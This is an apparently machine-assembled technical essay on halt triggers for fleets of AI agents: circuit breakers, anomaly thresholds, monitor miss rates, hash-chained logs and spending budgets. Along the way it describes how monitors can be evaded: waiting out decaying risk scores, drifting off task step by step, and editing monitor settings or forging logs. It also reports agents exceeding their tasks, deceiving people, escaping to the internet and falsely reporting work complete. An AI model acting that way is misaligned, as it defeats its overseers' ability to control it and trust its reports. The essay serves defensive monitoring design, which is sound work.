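US stock exchanges have used timed halts for years. For most large companies, the share price may normally move up to 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes while the rest of the market carries on. The exchange then reopens the share with an auction, and it can extend the pause if buy and sell orders don't balance. The auction tests whether normal trading can resume, much as a half-open breaker does.

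US stock markets also have a wider stop for falls across the whole market. If the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares normally stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% normally stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. In March 2020, the 7% halt occurred on four days, and the fall didn't reach 13% on any of them. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, but a pause didn't always end the decline. On 12 and 16 March, the index kept falling after trading resumed and closed down about 9.5% and 12%.

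The single-share halts caused problems of their own on 24 August 2015, when prices dropped sharply at the opening. Each halt was small and followed its own rule, but together they disrupted the whole market. Staff at the SEC, the market regulator in the Knight case, later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that trade like shares. That is an average of 2.7 each, so many resumed trading only to stop again. The wider halt didn't start because the market as a whole never fell by 7%. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds, and many complained that the halts made this harder.

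During a five-minute pause on an exchange, traders can reconsider and send new orders, so the conditions that caused the halt may change before trading resumes. In the refund shop, a pause doesn't change the price field. Waiting helps with temporary faults, such as an overloaded service, but a fault that needs a repair will still be there when the breaker closes.

### What repeated resets let through

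The main objection to automatic recovery is that each restart gives a lasting fault another chance to do harm. Take a breaker that opens after 3 bad actions and simply resets five minutes later. An hour contains 12 five-minute periods, so fast agents could perform

3 × 12 = 36 bad actions an hour, or 36 × 24 = 864 a day.

At $4,500 each, 36 wrong payments an hour come to $162,000, or almost $3.9 million a day, even though the breaker is working as designed. Nygard's breaker lets some calls fail because a failed call usually wastes only time, but here each one is a payment of the wrong amount.

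The breaker would have made little difference with the shop's slower agents. It would have opened at the third bad refund, at 10:11, blocked the one at 10:15 and closed again at 10:16. At that pace, three of every four bad refunds would still have gone out.

Supporters of automatic recovery answer that nobody needs to build the breaker this way. A proper half-open state allows one test call instead of three new actions. The breaker can also double its waiting time after each trip, from 5 minutes to 10, 20 and so on, or latch after several trips until a person unlocks it. For a fault that never passes, with agents fast enough to use every chance immediately, the totals are:

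| Rule after the breaker opens | Bad actions in the first hour | Bad actions in the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset every 5 minutes | 36 | 864 |
| One real test call every 5 minutes | 14 | 290 |
| Full reset, with the wait doubling each time | 12 | 27 |
| Full reset every 5 minutes, latch at the third trip | 9 | 9 |

A test that sends no money does better still, with three bad actions in all, as long as it detects the fault.

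Longer waits delay recovery after a fault passes. By the eighth trip, the wait has doubled to 640 minutes, so a service that recovers just after the breaker opens could stay cut off for more than ten hours. Engineers can cap the wait at, say, an hour, but the day's total then rises from 27 bad actions to 81.

With the latch, the breaker still recovers automatically from faults that pass, but not from those that last. Whether that is better than an immediate lockdown depends on how common lasting faults are. The lockdown stopped the shop's agents after four bad refunds, or $18,000. A latching breaker on all refunds would allow nine, or $40,500, which is $22,500 more if the fault persists. If the fault passes by itself, the breaker saves most of the $2,000 that a lockdown would cost. On these figures, the breaker is cheaper if fewer than about 8% of faults persist. If each bad action cost ten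 times as much, that limit would fall below 1%.

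## How many anomalies should trigger a halt

The refund shop's limit of 3 anomalies in 20 minutes stops a fault quickly, but four false anomalies can also occur within 20 minutes by chance and trigger a halt. How often this happens depends on how many agents the shop runs and how its software counts anomalies. Under this limit, 20 agents prone to false alarms would rarely cause a halt, while 200 of them would cause many a day.

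### What the software counts

*Agent System Operations* (2026) separates anomalies within one agent, such as faulty reasoning or tool use, from anomalies between agents, such as coordination failures. A $4,500 refund for a $45 pair of shoes belongs to the first group. If two agents each refund the same order, each refund can look correct on its own, and only a monitor that compares agents will detect the duplicate. Some anomalies appear only after a task ends, because an agent can run without visible faults and still fail the task by stopping too early.

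When anomalies are discovered late, whether they trigger a halt can depend on which time the software uses. Suppose a nightly check of the accounts finds five wrong refunds from the past day. If the software counts them by the time of the report, all five fall in the same minute and lock the system, but if it uses the time of the refund, they are hours apart and do not. The time of the refund better measures how fast a fault is doing harm, but using it means late findings need a separate limit.

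The operator must also choose whose anomalies to add together. One agent that keeps retrying a damaged attachment can produce four anomalies by itself, whereas the price fault produced four across three agents. The shop could lock everything if the anomalies come from at least two agents, and otherwise stop only the agent responsible. For large populations of agents, *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes indicators that no single agent's record would show, including a rapid rise in transactions between agents and one group having an unusual share of resources. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests measuring how strongly agents' actions correlate.

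A count of anomalies leaves out any activity that nobody monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced only at the end of August 2026 that the company had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Offline monitoring examines records afterwards, so it can reveal a pattern but often comes too late to stop an action.

### How old anomalies leave the count

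With a fixed window, the software counts anomalies from 10:00 to 10:20, then resets the count to zero. This is easy to program, but the result depends on where the boundaries fall. If the shop's windows had started at 10:10 and 10:30, the anomalies at 10:02 and 10:07 would not have counted toward the same total as the next two. If anomalies had continued at the same pace, the lockdown would have come at about 10:24, after two more bad refunds. A fault can also produce three anomalies in every window, or 216 a day, without reaching the limit.

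The shop uses a sliding window, which always covers the last 20 minutes and so has no fixed boundaries. It still never triggers a halt for a fault that causes one anomaly every seven minutes, because four of those span 21 minutes. That fault would pay out 205 wrong refunds a day, worth $922,500 at $4,500 each.

With a decaying count, each anomaly adds 1 to a score that shrinks steadily, for example by half every 20 minutes. On the Tuesday, the score at 10:15 would have been 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.64 = 3.27, so the lockdown would have come at the same moment. If anomalies arrive every g minutes and the score halves every h minutes, the score just after each anomaly approaches

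1 / (1 − 2^(−g/h)).

With h = 20, this exceeds 3 only if g is below about 11.7 minutes. The decaying count would therefore stop the seven-minute fault at its fifth anomaly, but not a fault that causes an anomaly every 12 minutes (120 a day).

A count that never decays will eventually trigger a halt for any fault the monitor keeps reporting, but it also accumulates false anomalies. If the 20 agents together produce one false anomaly an hour, the fourth arrives after four hours on average. Such a count suits short sessions or events that should never happen. One design from August 2026 uses a risk counter that never decays.

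In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the program goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The first limit stops an agent stuck on one forbidden action, and the second stops one that is blocked every so often but does permitted work in between.

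Neither would stop what Perez calls the drifting assistant, which leaves its assigned task one reasonable step at a time, because no single step is an anomaly. Detecting that kind of problem requires a longer record. rud.is (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because each request in a harmful campaign can look harmless. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes tracking the trend in an agent's behaviour instead of counting events. When the trend crosses one limit, software would remove some of the agent's tools and require human approval for high-impact actions. It would freeze the agent at a second limit, but the proposal doesn't specify either limit.

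*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) bases the response on how long drift lasts. If a measure of drift exceeds its limit but falls back within a set time, the system recovers automatically. If the measure stays above the limit for the whole period, an authority outside the system that runs the agents handles the halt. An agent that misbehaves in short bursts might therefore keep qualifying for automatic recovery. The design also forbids the system that runs the agents to change its baseline for judging them while it is running.

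### AgentCity's proposed limits

*AgentCity* gives the most detailed published thresholds. Its scheme freezes an agent after more than 40 tool calls or 120 messages on one task. It also checks whether the agent's output differs too much from its usual work. Software turns the output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far this lies from the average of the agent's last 20 tasks. The agent freezes if the distance is more than 2 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of those earlier results) and a second scorer from another supplier agrees. Scoring starts after the agent has completed five tasks.

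This baseline moves with the agent. If an agent changes slightly with every task, after 20 tasks the software compares it only with work that has already drifted. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it would make legitimate changes, such as the rise in returns after Christmas, look anomalous until somebody updates the baseline.

In one passage, a full stop follows if more than three freezes occur within 20 minutes. In another, the limit is three. The accompanying pseudocode counts each agent's freezes separately, stopping everything at three for an agent without a good reputation and at up to six for one with the best. These differences would change the outcome in the refund shop. If each bad refund had caused a freeze, the stop would have come at 10:15 under the first version and at 10:11 under the second. Under the third, it wouldn't have come by 10:15, since no agent had issued more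 than two of the four refunds. A frozen agent also has little chance to collect further freezes unless it works on several tasks at once or people release it quickly.

*AgentCity* proposes these numbers without having tested them; its experiments were still in progress when it was published, and it describes all its claims as hypotheses. It mentions 500 recorded runs for calibrating the deviation limit but reports no rates of false or missed alarms. The published values are defaults, and operators could choose anything from 1 to 5 standard deviations, 5 to 200 tool calls, 10 to 500 messages and 2 to 10 freezes.

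### How often chance alone reaches the limit

Suppose each refund agent causes 0.05 false anomalies an hour, or one in 20 hours of work. If the false anomalies are independent of one another, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k of them in a window:

P(N = k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the average number per window. For 20 agents and 20 minutes, λ = 0.05 × 20 × 1/3 = 0.33. The probability of more than three is what remains after subtracting the chances of zero, one, two and three:

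P(N > 3) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

A day has 72 such windows, so false anomalies alone would lock the shop about once in 35 days. With 200 agents, λ is 3.33 and the probability rises to 43% per window. Ten times as many agents therefore cause about a thousand times as many false halts. The last column of the table shows the lowest limit that would keep false halts at least 35 days apart on average.

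| Agents | Windows with more than 3 false anomalies | False halts at that limit | Limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04% | One in 35 days | More than 3 |
| 50 | 1.0% | One in 32 hours | More than 5 |
| 100 | 8.8% | 6 a day | More than 7 |
| 200 | 43% | 31 a day | More than 11 |

A limit set as a number of anomalies therefore has to rise with the size of the fleet, but less than proportionally. For 200 agents, the limit rises from 3 to 11, whereas a proportional increase would raise it to 30.

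The higher limit does little harm when a fault affects every agent. With 200 agents reading the same bad prices, a wrong refund would go out every 26 seconds, and the twelfth would come within five minutes. But a single faulty agent doesn't make mistakes any faster in a larger fleet. If it makes one every five minutes, the fleet's count will seldom reach 12. A second limit for each agent solves this. Stopping any agent at its third anomaly in 20 minutes would cause a false stop among the 200 only about once in 91 days.

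These figures are for fixed windows. Under the shop's sliding window, a halt begins when a new anomaly arrives and exactly three others arrived in the previous 20 minutes. The chance of exactly three is 0.44%, and one false anomaly arrives each hour, so the shop should expect a false halt about every 226 hours. That is every nine or ten days, compared with every 35 days under fixed windows.

Longer windows also trigger halts more often. *AgentCity* doubles its window after each full stop, which is meant to prevent an attacker from forcing repeated stops with harmless-looking anomalies, but this makes the next stop easier to cause unless the limit also rises. For the 20 refund agents, lengthening fixed windows from 20 to 40 minutes would cause a false halt about every six days.

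The formula's weakest assumption is that false anomalies occur independently. If an update to the monitor makes it misread the shop's new refund form, all 20 agents become anomalous within minutes, and no limit below 20 prevents the halt. Nobody can distinguish this from the price fault by the count alone, because that fault also affected several agents at once. The shop could run the old version of the monitor beside the new one for a few days and investigate when only the new one flags an anomaly. Poisson figures for very rare events are especially doubtful, because one bad update a year can cause more false halts than years of unrelated errors.

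### Why most halts can be false

Even if a rule rarely halts by mistake, most of its halts can be false when real trouble is rarer still. Suppose one 20-minute window in 10,000 contains real trouble and the rule catches 80% of it. Over a million windows, or 38 years, the shop has 100 windows with real trouble, and the rule halts in 80 of them and misses 20. With a false-halt rate of 0.04%, it also halts falsely about 395 times, so only about 1 in 6 of the 475 halts is for real trouble.

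With the more sensitive sliding window, the share of halts that are real is closer to 1 in 20. That can still be acceptable, because the earlier figures imply that halting is worthwhile if about 1 halt in 45 is real and needs a full stop. With 200 agents and the limit still at 3, fewer than 1 halt in 5,000 would be real if trouble stayed equally rare, and the rule would be worthless.

Small changes to the limit have a large effect. Allowing four anomalies instead of three would cut the shop's false halts under fixed windows from 395 to 26 in a million. Even if the rule then caught only 70% of real trouble, about three in four halts would be responses to real trouble. On the Tuesday, the higher limit would have let through one more bad refund, costing another $4,500.

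A delay could remove that cost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting action in a market, to give people and other agents more time to respond. If the shop held each refund for 20 minutes, the one approved at 10:02 would go out at 10:22. A lockdown at 10:15 or 10:20 would come before any bad refunds went out, and would prevent them all if it also stopped the queued refunds.

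For serious misbehaviour, the base rate may be far lower than in this example. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four models that had reached the open internet, or about one per 120 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.4% of the transcripts would have produced about 1.9 million false alarms.

### How much monitors miss

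The 80% catch rate in the example may be too high. Axios reports a test from Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated cases of misbehaviour. The monitoring caught 8 cases every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. Axios gives the overall result as 50% caught, which apparently counts every case caught at least once in ten runs. The first 8 cases account for 80 detections and the next 12 for between 12 and 108, so the monitoring caught the misbehaviour in between 23% and 47% of the 400 runs. Anthropic designed these cases specially, so they don't show how much everyday misbehaviour its monitoring misses.

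Missed anomalies can greatly delay a lockdown under a counting rule. If the shop's monitor had caught each bad refund with a probability of one half, it would have made its fourth report after eight bad refunds on average. But only five bad refunds fit into any 20 minutes at that pace, and the monitor would have to catch four of them to trigger the lockdown. On average, the lockdown would come after 15 or 16 bad refunds, totaling about $70,000, instead of after four. If the monitor could not detect this kind of error at all, the lockdown would never come.

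More recent figures exist for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which judges single actions. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session in which one approval request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, then gave the classifier the same commands. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic test on real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. According to gu-log (2026), there were 52 such cases.

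The worst result comes from a test outside the company, by researchers from HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the test, which used routine server maintenance tasks and varied how specific the instructions were, how much an action could affect and how risky it was. Another Claude model labelled the 253 resulting actions as safe or unsafe, with some human checking.

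| Test of the auto mode classifier | Dangerous actions missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks, after strengthening | 7% (12% before) | Anthropic |
| Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Real cases of agents going too far | 17% | Resilient Cyber |
| Server maintenance with varied instructions | 81% | BestHub |

The rates seem to differ so much mainly because the tests differ. An obviously destructive command is easy to recognise, while deleting a file during a clean-up is dangerous only if the user wanted to keep it. The outside test also used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. An operator who needs a catch rate for a lockdown has to measure it on its own agents' work.

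*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which agents both exceeded their task and deceived someone. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Both judgements were made in hindsight, by people who already knew what to look for.

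### Requiring monitors to agree

An operator can reduce errors by running several monitors and setting how many must object before an event counts. Let f be the probability that one monitor raises a false alarm, and m the probability that it misses real trouble. If the monitors err independently, the formulas are as follows, with an example for f = 1% and m = 20%:

| Rule | False alarm | Missed trouble | Example: false | Example: missed |
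|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | f | m | 1% | 20% |
| One of two | 2f − f² | m² | 1.99% | 4% |
| Two of two | f² | 2m − m² | 0.01% | 36% |
| Two of three | 3f² − 2f³ | 3m² − 2m³ | 0.03% | 10.4% |

If either of two monitors can raise the alarm, missed trouble is much rarer than with a single monitor, but false alarms almost double. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. Requiring two of three reduces both kinds of error but takes a third monitor. An operator who fears overpayments more than interruptions would let either of two monitors raise the alarm. *AgentCity* requires both of its scorers to agree.

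Claude Code's classifier blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it, which reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. According to gu-log, on 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the full pipeline 0.4%. On the 52 cases of agents going too far, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full pipeline 17%. The second stage thus cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

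The formulas overstate the benefit of combining monitors if the monitors make the same mistakes. Suppose two monitors give identical answers half the time and independent answers otherwise. Under the two-of-two rule, the false-alarm rate in the example is then 0.5% instead of 0.01%, fifty times higher. This difference could determine whether the full stop in *AgentCity* is usable. *AgentCity* assumes that results follow a bell curve, so 2.28% of normal outputs would exceed its limit of 2 standard deviations. If 20 agents each finish a task every five minutes, a single scorer would cause more than three false freezes in about 11% of 20-minute windows. Two independent scorers would do so in about one window in eight million, but two that always erred together would do so as often as one.

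*AgentCity* uses two scorers from different suppliers for this reason. But both measure how unusual a text is, so a customer who writes in Portuguese might set off both. The paper also warns that when several agents check a result by repeating the work, their errors can be almost perfectly correlated if they share an underlying model.

Such correlation can be strong, as it was in Anthropic's 40 simulated cases. If the ten attempts on each case had been independent, with a catch rate of at least 23%, all ten would have failed on at most about 3 cases. Instead, all ten failed on 20, which suggests that running the same monitor again mostly repeats its misses.

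A monitor may also share blind spots with the agent. Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier appeared to run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the agent in the test by HKUST and ETH Zurich. That test doesn't establish whether the shared model caused the missed actions. Still, the refund shop would gain more from a second check that uses no language model, such as the rule that no refund may exceed what the customer paid.

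## Integrity failures and budget breaches as triggers

The refund shop tolerates three anomalies in 20 minutes but locks at the first integrity failure. An anomaly casts doubt on an agent's work, but the operator can still rely on the monitor to report the next one. After an integrity failure, the monitor, the records or the rules may be unreliable, so the operator can't count on a second warning. If someone had edited the monitor's settings at 9:50 that Tuesday so that refunds up to $5,000 counted as normal, the monitor would have reported none of the four bad refunds, and the anomaly count would have stayed at zero for as long as the fault lasted. The budget trigger has the same weakness because it depends on a spending record that someone could also change.

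Counting integrity failures wouldn't help much anyway. The limit of three anomalies allows for a monitor's chance errors, but chance plays almost no part in comparing a file with its recorded fingerprint. A changed file fails the comparison every time, so waiting for a fourth failure provides no new evidence.

### Checking code, policies and tool definitions

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. When the shop releases a new version of its system, it can record the hashes of the agents' code, the refund policy, the monitor's settings and the tool definitions, which describe each tool to the model. It then signs this list with a private key that it keeps off the servers where the agents run. Before the agents start, and at intervals afterwards, the control layer verifies the signature,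 recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. Without the signature, anyone able to change the refund policy could probably also update its hash in the list.

The control layer has to check every file on the list, because a deleted file would pass if it checked only the files it found on the disk. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is missing. They examined the checks in their own catalogue that decide whether an agent's work is finished, and found 47 vacuous ones in code that had already passed review and shipped.

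Matching hashes show only that the files are the ones the shop approved. The price fault changed no code, policy or tool definition, so every hash would have matched on the Tuesday. The control layer would also miss an edit that someone reversed before the next check.

### A log that reveals alterations

A log changes with every action, so the shop can't record the log's hash in advance, but it can chain the entries together. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which each entry contains a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash, which the software calculates from those two values and the entry's contents.

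A toy hash function is enough to show how this works. Let an entry's hash be the last three digits of

17 × previous hash + entry number + refund in dollars.

Starting from zero, three refunds produce this log:

| Entry | Refund | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 | 0 | 46 |
| 2 | $4,500 | 46 | 284 |
| 3 | $30 | 284 | 861 |

Someone who wants to hide the bad refund changes $4,500 to $45 in the second entry. The control layer recalculates that entry's hash as 17 × 46 + 2 + 45 = 829, which doesn't match the recorded 284. If the forger replaces 284 with 829 in the second entry, the third entry still gives 284 as the previous hash. If the forger corrects that too, the third entry's own hash should be 126, not 861. The forger has to rewrite every later entry before the log passes all its own checks.

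But the last hash is now 126. If the shop had copied the original 861 to a place the forger can't reach, comparing the two numbers would expose the change. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that doesn't allow overwriting for that copy. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, whose results have up to 78 digits, because with only three digits a forger could easily find a false entry with the right hash.

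A chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications in the log an agent's surrounding software kept about itself. The chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. In the shop, the payment service has an independent list of refunds, so comparing it with the agents' log every few minutes would reveal a refund missing from the log, even if the chain is intact.

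Standards for such logs are still developing. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, defines a log format for agents with SHA-256 chains and optional signatures. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but doesn't prescribe any cryptographic protection for the records. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, includes protecting such records from unauthorised changes and deletion.

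### When the monitor goes silent

A crashed monitor reports no anomalies, just like a working one that has found none. To distinguish the two, the monitor can send the control layer a short signal at regular intervals, and the control layer can treat a missing signal as an integrity failure.

The operator has to decide how many of the monitor's signals can go missing before the system locks. Suppose the monitor sends a signal every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses one in 1,000. Locking at the first missing signal would cause eight or nine false halts a day. Waiting for three missing in a row would reduce that to about one every 300 years if losses were independent, although a network fault lasting half a minute would still cause a halt. Waiting also means the system could run for up to 30 seconds without a monitor, which is acceptable for the refund shop but would not be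 for a trading firm like Knight.

A regular signal from the monitor proves only that the monitor is running. If the signal includes the number of the last action the monitor examined, the control layer can also detect whether the monitor has fallen behind. Every hour, the shop could also plant a test refund that a working monitor must flag.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that handles all governed requests to AI models at the payment company PayPal. The gateway refuses requests if the service that checks access and spending is unavailable, but lets them continue if the service that collects performance statistics is unavailable. The refund shop's agents have to stop if their monitor is lost, because a trigger depends on it, even though it only watches, as a statistics service does. Failing closed need not make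 a system unreliable. PayPal reports 99.999% availability for the gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers.

### LoopHarness and its latched risk score

The August 2026 design whose risk counter doesn't decay, from *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), combines these integrity checks with budgets. Wu, Jia and colleagues observe that most safeguards for agents keep no record once a task ends, while the agent carries its memory into the next one. If a safeguard stops 95% of attacks and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one success in 14 tasks is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. They caution that failures often aren't independent, because a fixed rule blocks the same attack every time. But an attacker can also spread an attack over several tasks, none of which looks suspicious alone.

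LoopHarness runs outside the agent and its usual safeguards and keeps its safety records from one task to the next. Its memory log is a hash chain that uses a secret key in each calculation, so a forger without the key can't rebuild the chain. At the end of each round of work, a checkpoint authenticates the log's length, the risk score and the budget counters together. LoopHarness can restore an earlier version of the log after tampering, but it never restores earlier counters, so an attacker can't use a rollback to regain a spent budget.

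The risk score after each round is

risk = max(new risk, γ × previous risk).

The score's decay factor, γ, starts below 1, so old evidence fades. Once a fixed rule detects a violation such as altered memory, a forged origin or the return of rejected work, γ becomes 1 permanently and the score can no longer fall. A high score alone doesn't trigger this change, and neither does ordinary high-impact work.

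Wu and colleagues tested the latch with a warning of 0.8, after which any task that needed a risk below 0.5 was blocked. The attacker then waited through one, two or four quiet rounds before the dangerous task came up. With γ = 0.7, two quiet rounds were enough:

| Quiet rounds | Risk with decay | Attacks that succeeded with decay | Attacks that succeeded with the latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0% | 0% |
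| 2 | 0.39 | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 97.5% | 0% |

Without a latch, a patient attacker only has to wait a fixed number of rounds, however long the agent runs. The decaying anomaly count and any lockdown that ends after a set time have the same weakness.

LoopHarness also has budgets that force a halt. One limits the number of irreversible actions that break the authorisation rules or come with evidence of an attack. Another limits the use of its more expensive checking model. If the first budget is B and at most m irreversible actions can happen between checks of the counter, at most B + m − 1 rule-breaking actions can occur. With B = 3 and m = 2, the counter could stand at 2 after one check, and two more such actions could follow before the next, for a total of four. This limit doesn't depend on any model's judgement. For unauthorised actions that the rules accept, LoopHarness relies on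 a checker, and the expected number is at most m/δ, where δ is the lowest probability that the checker catches a round containing one. If δ is one half in the same example, the expected number of these actions is at most four.

In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on 200 simulated tasks. Between 88.4% and 97.6% of attacks succeeded against the five simpler configurations, compared with 0.1% against LoopHarness. LoopHarness also completed 96.9% of the corresponding harmless tasks, almost as many as an agent with no safeguards. One of the attacks changed a stored policy after a simulated crash. It never succeeded against the full system, but it succeeded in 96% of runs when the researchers removed the memory check, which is direct evidence that integrity checks are valuable.

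These large differences partly reflect the choice of attacks. Wu and colleagues aimed each kind at one component of LoopHarness, and most attacks left evidence only in records that the simpler systems didn't keep. In a separate test on held-out tasks, where the attacks left visible evidence, the usual safeguards alone let through 6.2% of attacks over 20 rounds, and LoopHarness let through none. LoopHarness never halted in 15.7% of the ten-round attacks, yet none of them succeeded, so blocking individual steps was sometimes enough. The researchers used only one random seed and one assignment of models to roles. LoopHarness can also miss the deletion of log entries added since the last checkpoint.

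LoopHarness's most serious practical problem is its latch. When an attacker tried only to set the latch, LoopHarness did not complete all of its harmless work in any run. The tested version had no procedure for clearing the latch. None of these runs recorded a forced halt from the budgets or the memory check, so work stopped without the event that is supposed to alert the operator. A shop that used this design to process refunds could lose a day's work to one forged message. Wu and colleagues conclude that the system needs an authenticated way to clear the latch for only the affected work.

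### False integrity alarms

Most changes to a company's software come from its own staff. Suppose the shop releases ten updates a week and someone forgets to register the new hashes for one in every hundred. That causes about five false lockdowns a year. If real tampering happens once in ten years, the shop has 52 false lockdowns for each real one, which cost $104,000 at $2,000 each. The trigger is worth keeping only if tampering would do more damage than that, or if the shop makes false lockdowns rarer, for example by having the release software register the hashes.

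The hash also won't match if the control layer reads the refund policy while the release software is still saving it. The release software can avoid this by writing the new policy to a separate file and switching to it only when it is complete. PayPal's gateway keeps using the last valid policy if a new one fails to load, but refuses to start if it has no valid policy. The refund shop would avoid many halts if it didn't lock down for failed updates that never took effect. An unexplained change to the policy in use still needs a lockdown.

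Deleting customers' data, as privacy law may require, can also break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the customer's data. The operator can then erase the data, keep the fingerprint and record the deletion as a new entry.

Windows updates have caused false integrity alarms at scale. BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption feature, can store its key in a security chip that releases it only if the computer's startup software matches earlier measurements. Otherwise the computer stays locked until someone enters a 48-digit recovery key. In July 2024, Microsoft acknowledged that its monthly security update was sending some computers to the recovery screen, and it released a fix in August. In May 2025, another update made a system process crash on some Windows 10 computers with certain Intel processors. The crash started an automatic repair,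 after which BitLocker asked for the recovery key. Microsoft released an emergency fix within days.

Nobody had attacked these computers, but BitLocker can't distinguish an attacker's change from a faulty update. The false alarm was a brief nuisance for owners who had the recovery key at hand and a serious problem for the rest. A company with hundreds of affected machines had to unlock them one by one. The refund shop could face the same problem if a supplier's update changes a file on all its servers overnight.

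### What a budget can limit

The shop's third trigger, spending above $100 a day, is meant to catch faults like one that Carbowitz and Kumar (2026) describe in *SPOQ*, a method for coordinating coding agents. An agent didn't recognise that a software package was already installed, ran the installation command more than 100 times and used about $15 in tokens before anyone noticed. They estimate that similar failures in ten or more parallel agents could cost over $100 an hour. They extrapolated from one agent, so the estimate indicates only the rough scale.

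Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of such overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. In the worst case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Khan searched specifically for failures, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are.

Money is only one of the things an operator can limit:

| Budget | Fault it can catch | Fault it can miss |
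|---|---|---|
| Money | Repeated use of expensive models or tools | A free program that never ends |
| Tokens | Long outputs and repeated model calls | High fees for other tools |
| Time | A stuck task | Fast, harmful work |
| Tool calls | Endless retries | One very damaging call |
| Risk | A series of suspicious actions | A harmful action that looks authorised |

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives an example of the first gap. An agent asked to monitor something started two background programs that would run forever, then reported that the setup was complete. Those programs could keep using the computer without further model calls, so a token budget wouldn't stop them. In another test, an outsider drew agents into a long exchange that consumed their owner's resources. A customer could do the same to the refund shop by sending long messages until the day's $100 is spent and every refund stops.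 A small budget for each customer would make this harder.

Budgets for individual agents can fail if the agents can renew them. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider systems in which a failed task can send work back to an earlier one and restore its allowance of attempts. Two tasks can then send work back to each other forever without running out of attempts. To prevent this, they limit the whole system to R such repairs. The total number of attempts is then at most R + 1 times the sum of all the tasks' allowances. For example, twenty tasks with three attempts each and two permitted repairs could make at most 60 × 3 = 180 attempts.

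Carbowitz and Kumar recommend a warning at 80% of the budget, slower work at 90% and a halt at 100%, though they present these limits as advice rather than tested results. In the refund shop, a fault costing $100 an hour would take six minutes to raise spending from $80 to $90. If the control layer then halved the agents' speed, the last $10 would take another 12 minutes. A supervisor would have 18 minutes between the warning and the halt to find the fault, or to raise the limit if the shop was simply busy after a holiday.

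A budget also needs testing. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own project documented six limits that no code enforced. The shop can check for this by setting the limit to $1 in a test system and confirming that the agents stop. PayPal first runs new budgets in a trial mode that records what they would have blocked, which helps find limits that are too low.

PayPal's spending blocks end automatically when the next day, week or month begins. This suits an employee who has used up an allowance but not a faulty agent, so the refund shop latches its budget lockdown.

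### Twenty agents at $99

A budget can fail even if the software checks it before every call. Suppose the shop has spent $99 and all 20 agents want to make a call at the same moment. Each check finds $99, which is below the limit, and lets the call through. Each call then costs $2, so the total rises to

$99 + 20 × $2 = $139.

Agents can overspend even when every check is correct at the time the control layer makes it, because the control layer compares only past spending with the limit and ignores calls that are about to add to it. Khan reproduced this fault with several agents that shared a counter without a lock, and they overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent when the counter was locked so that only one agent at a time could check it and claim money.

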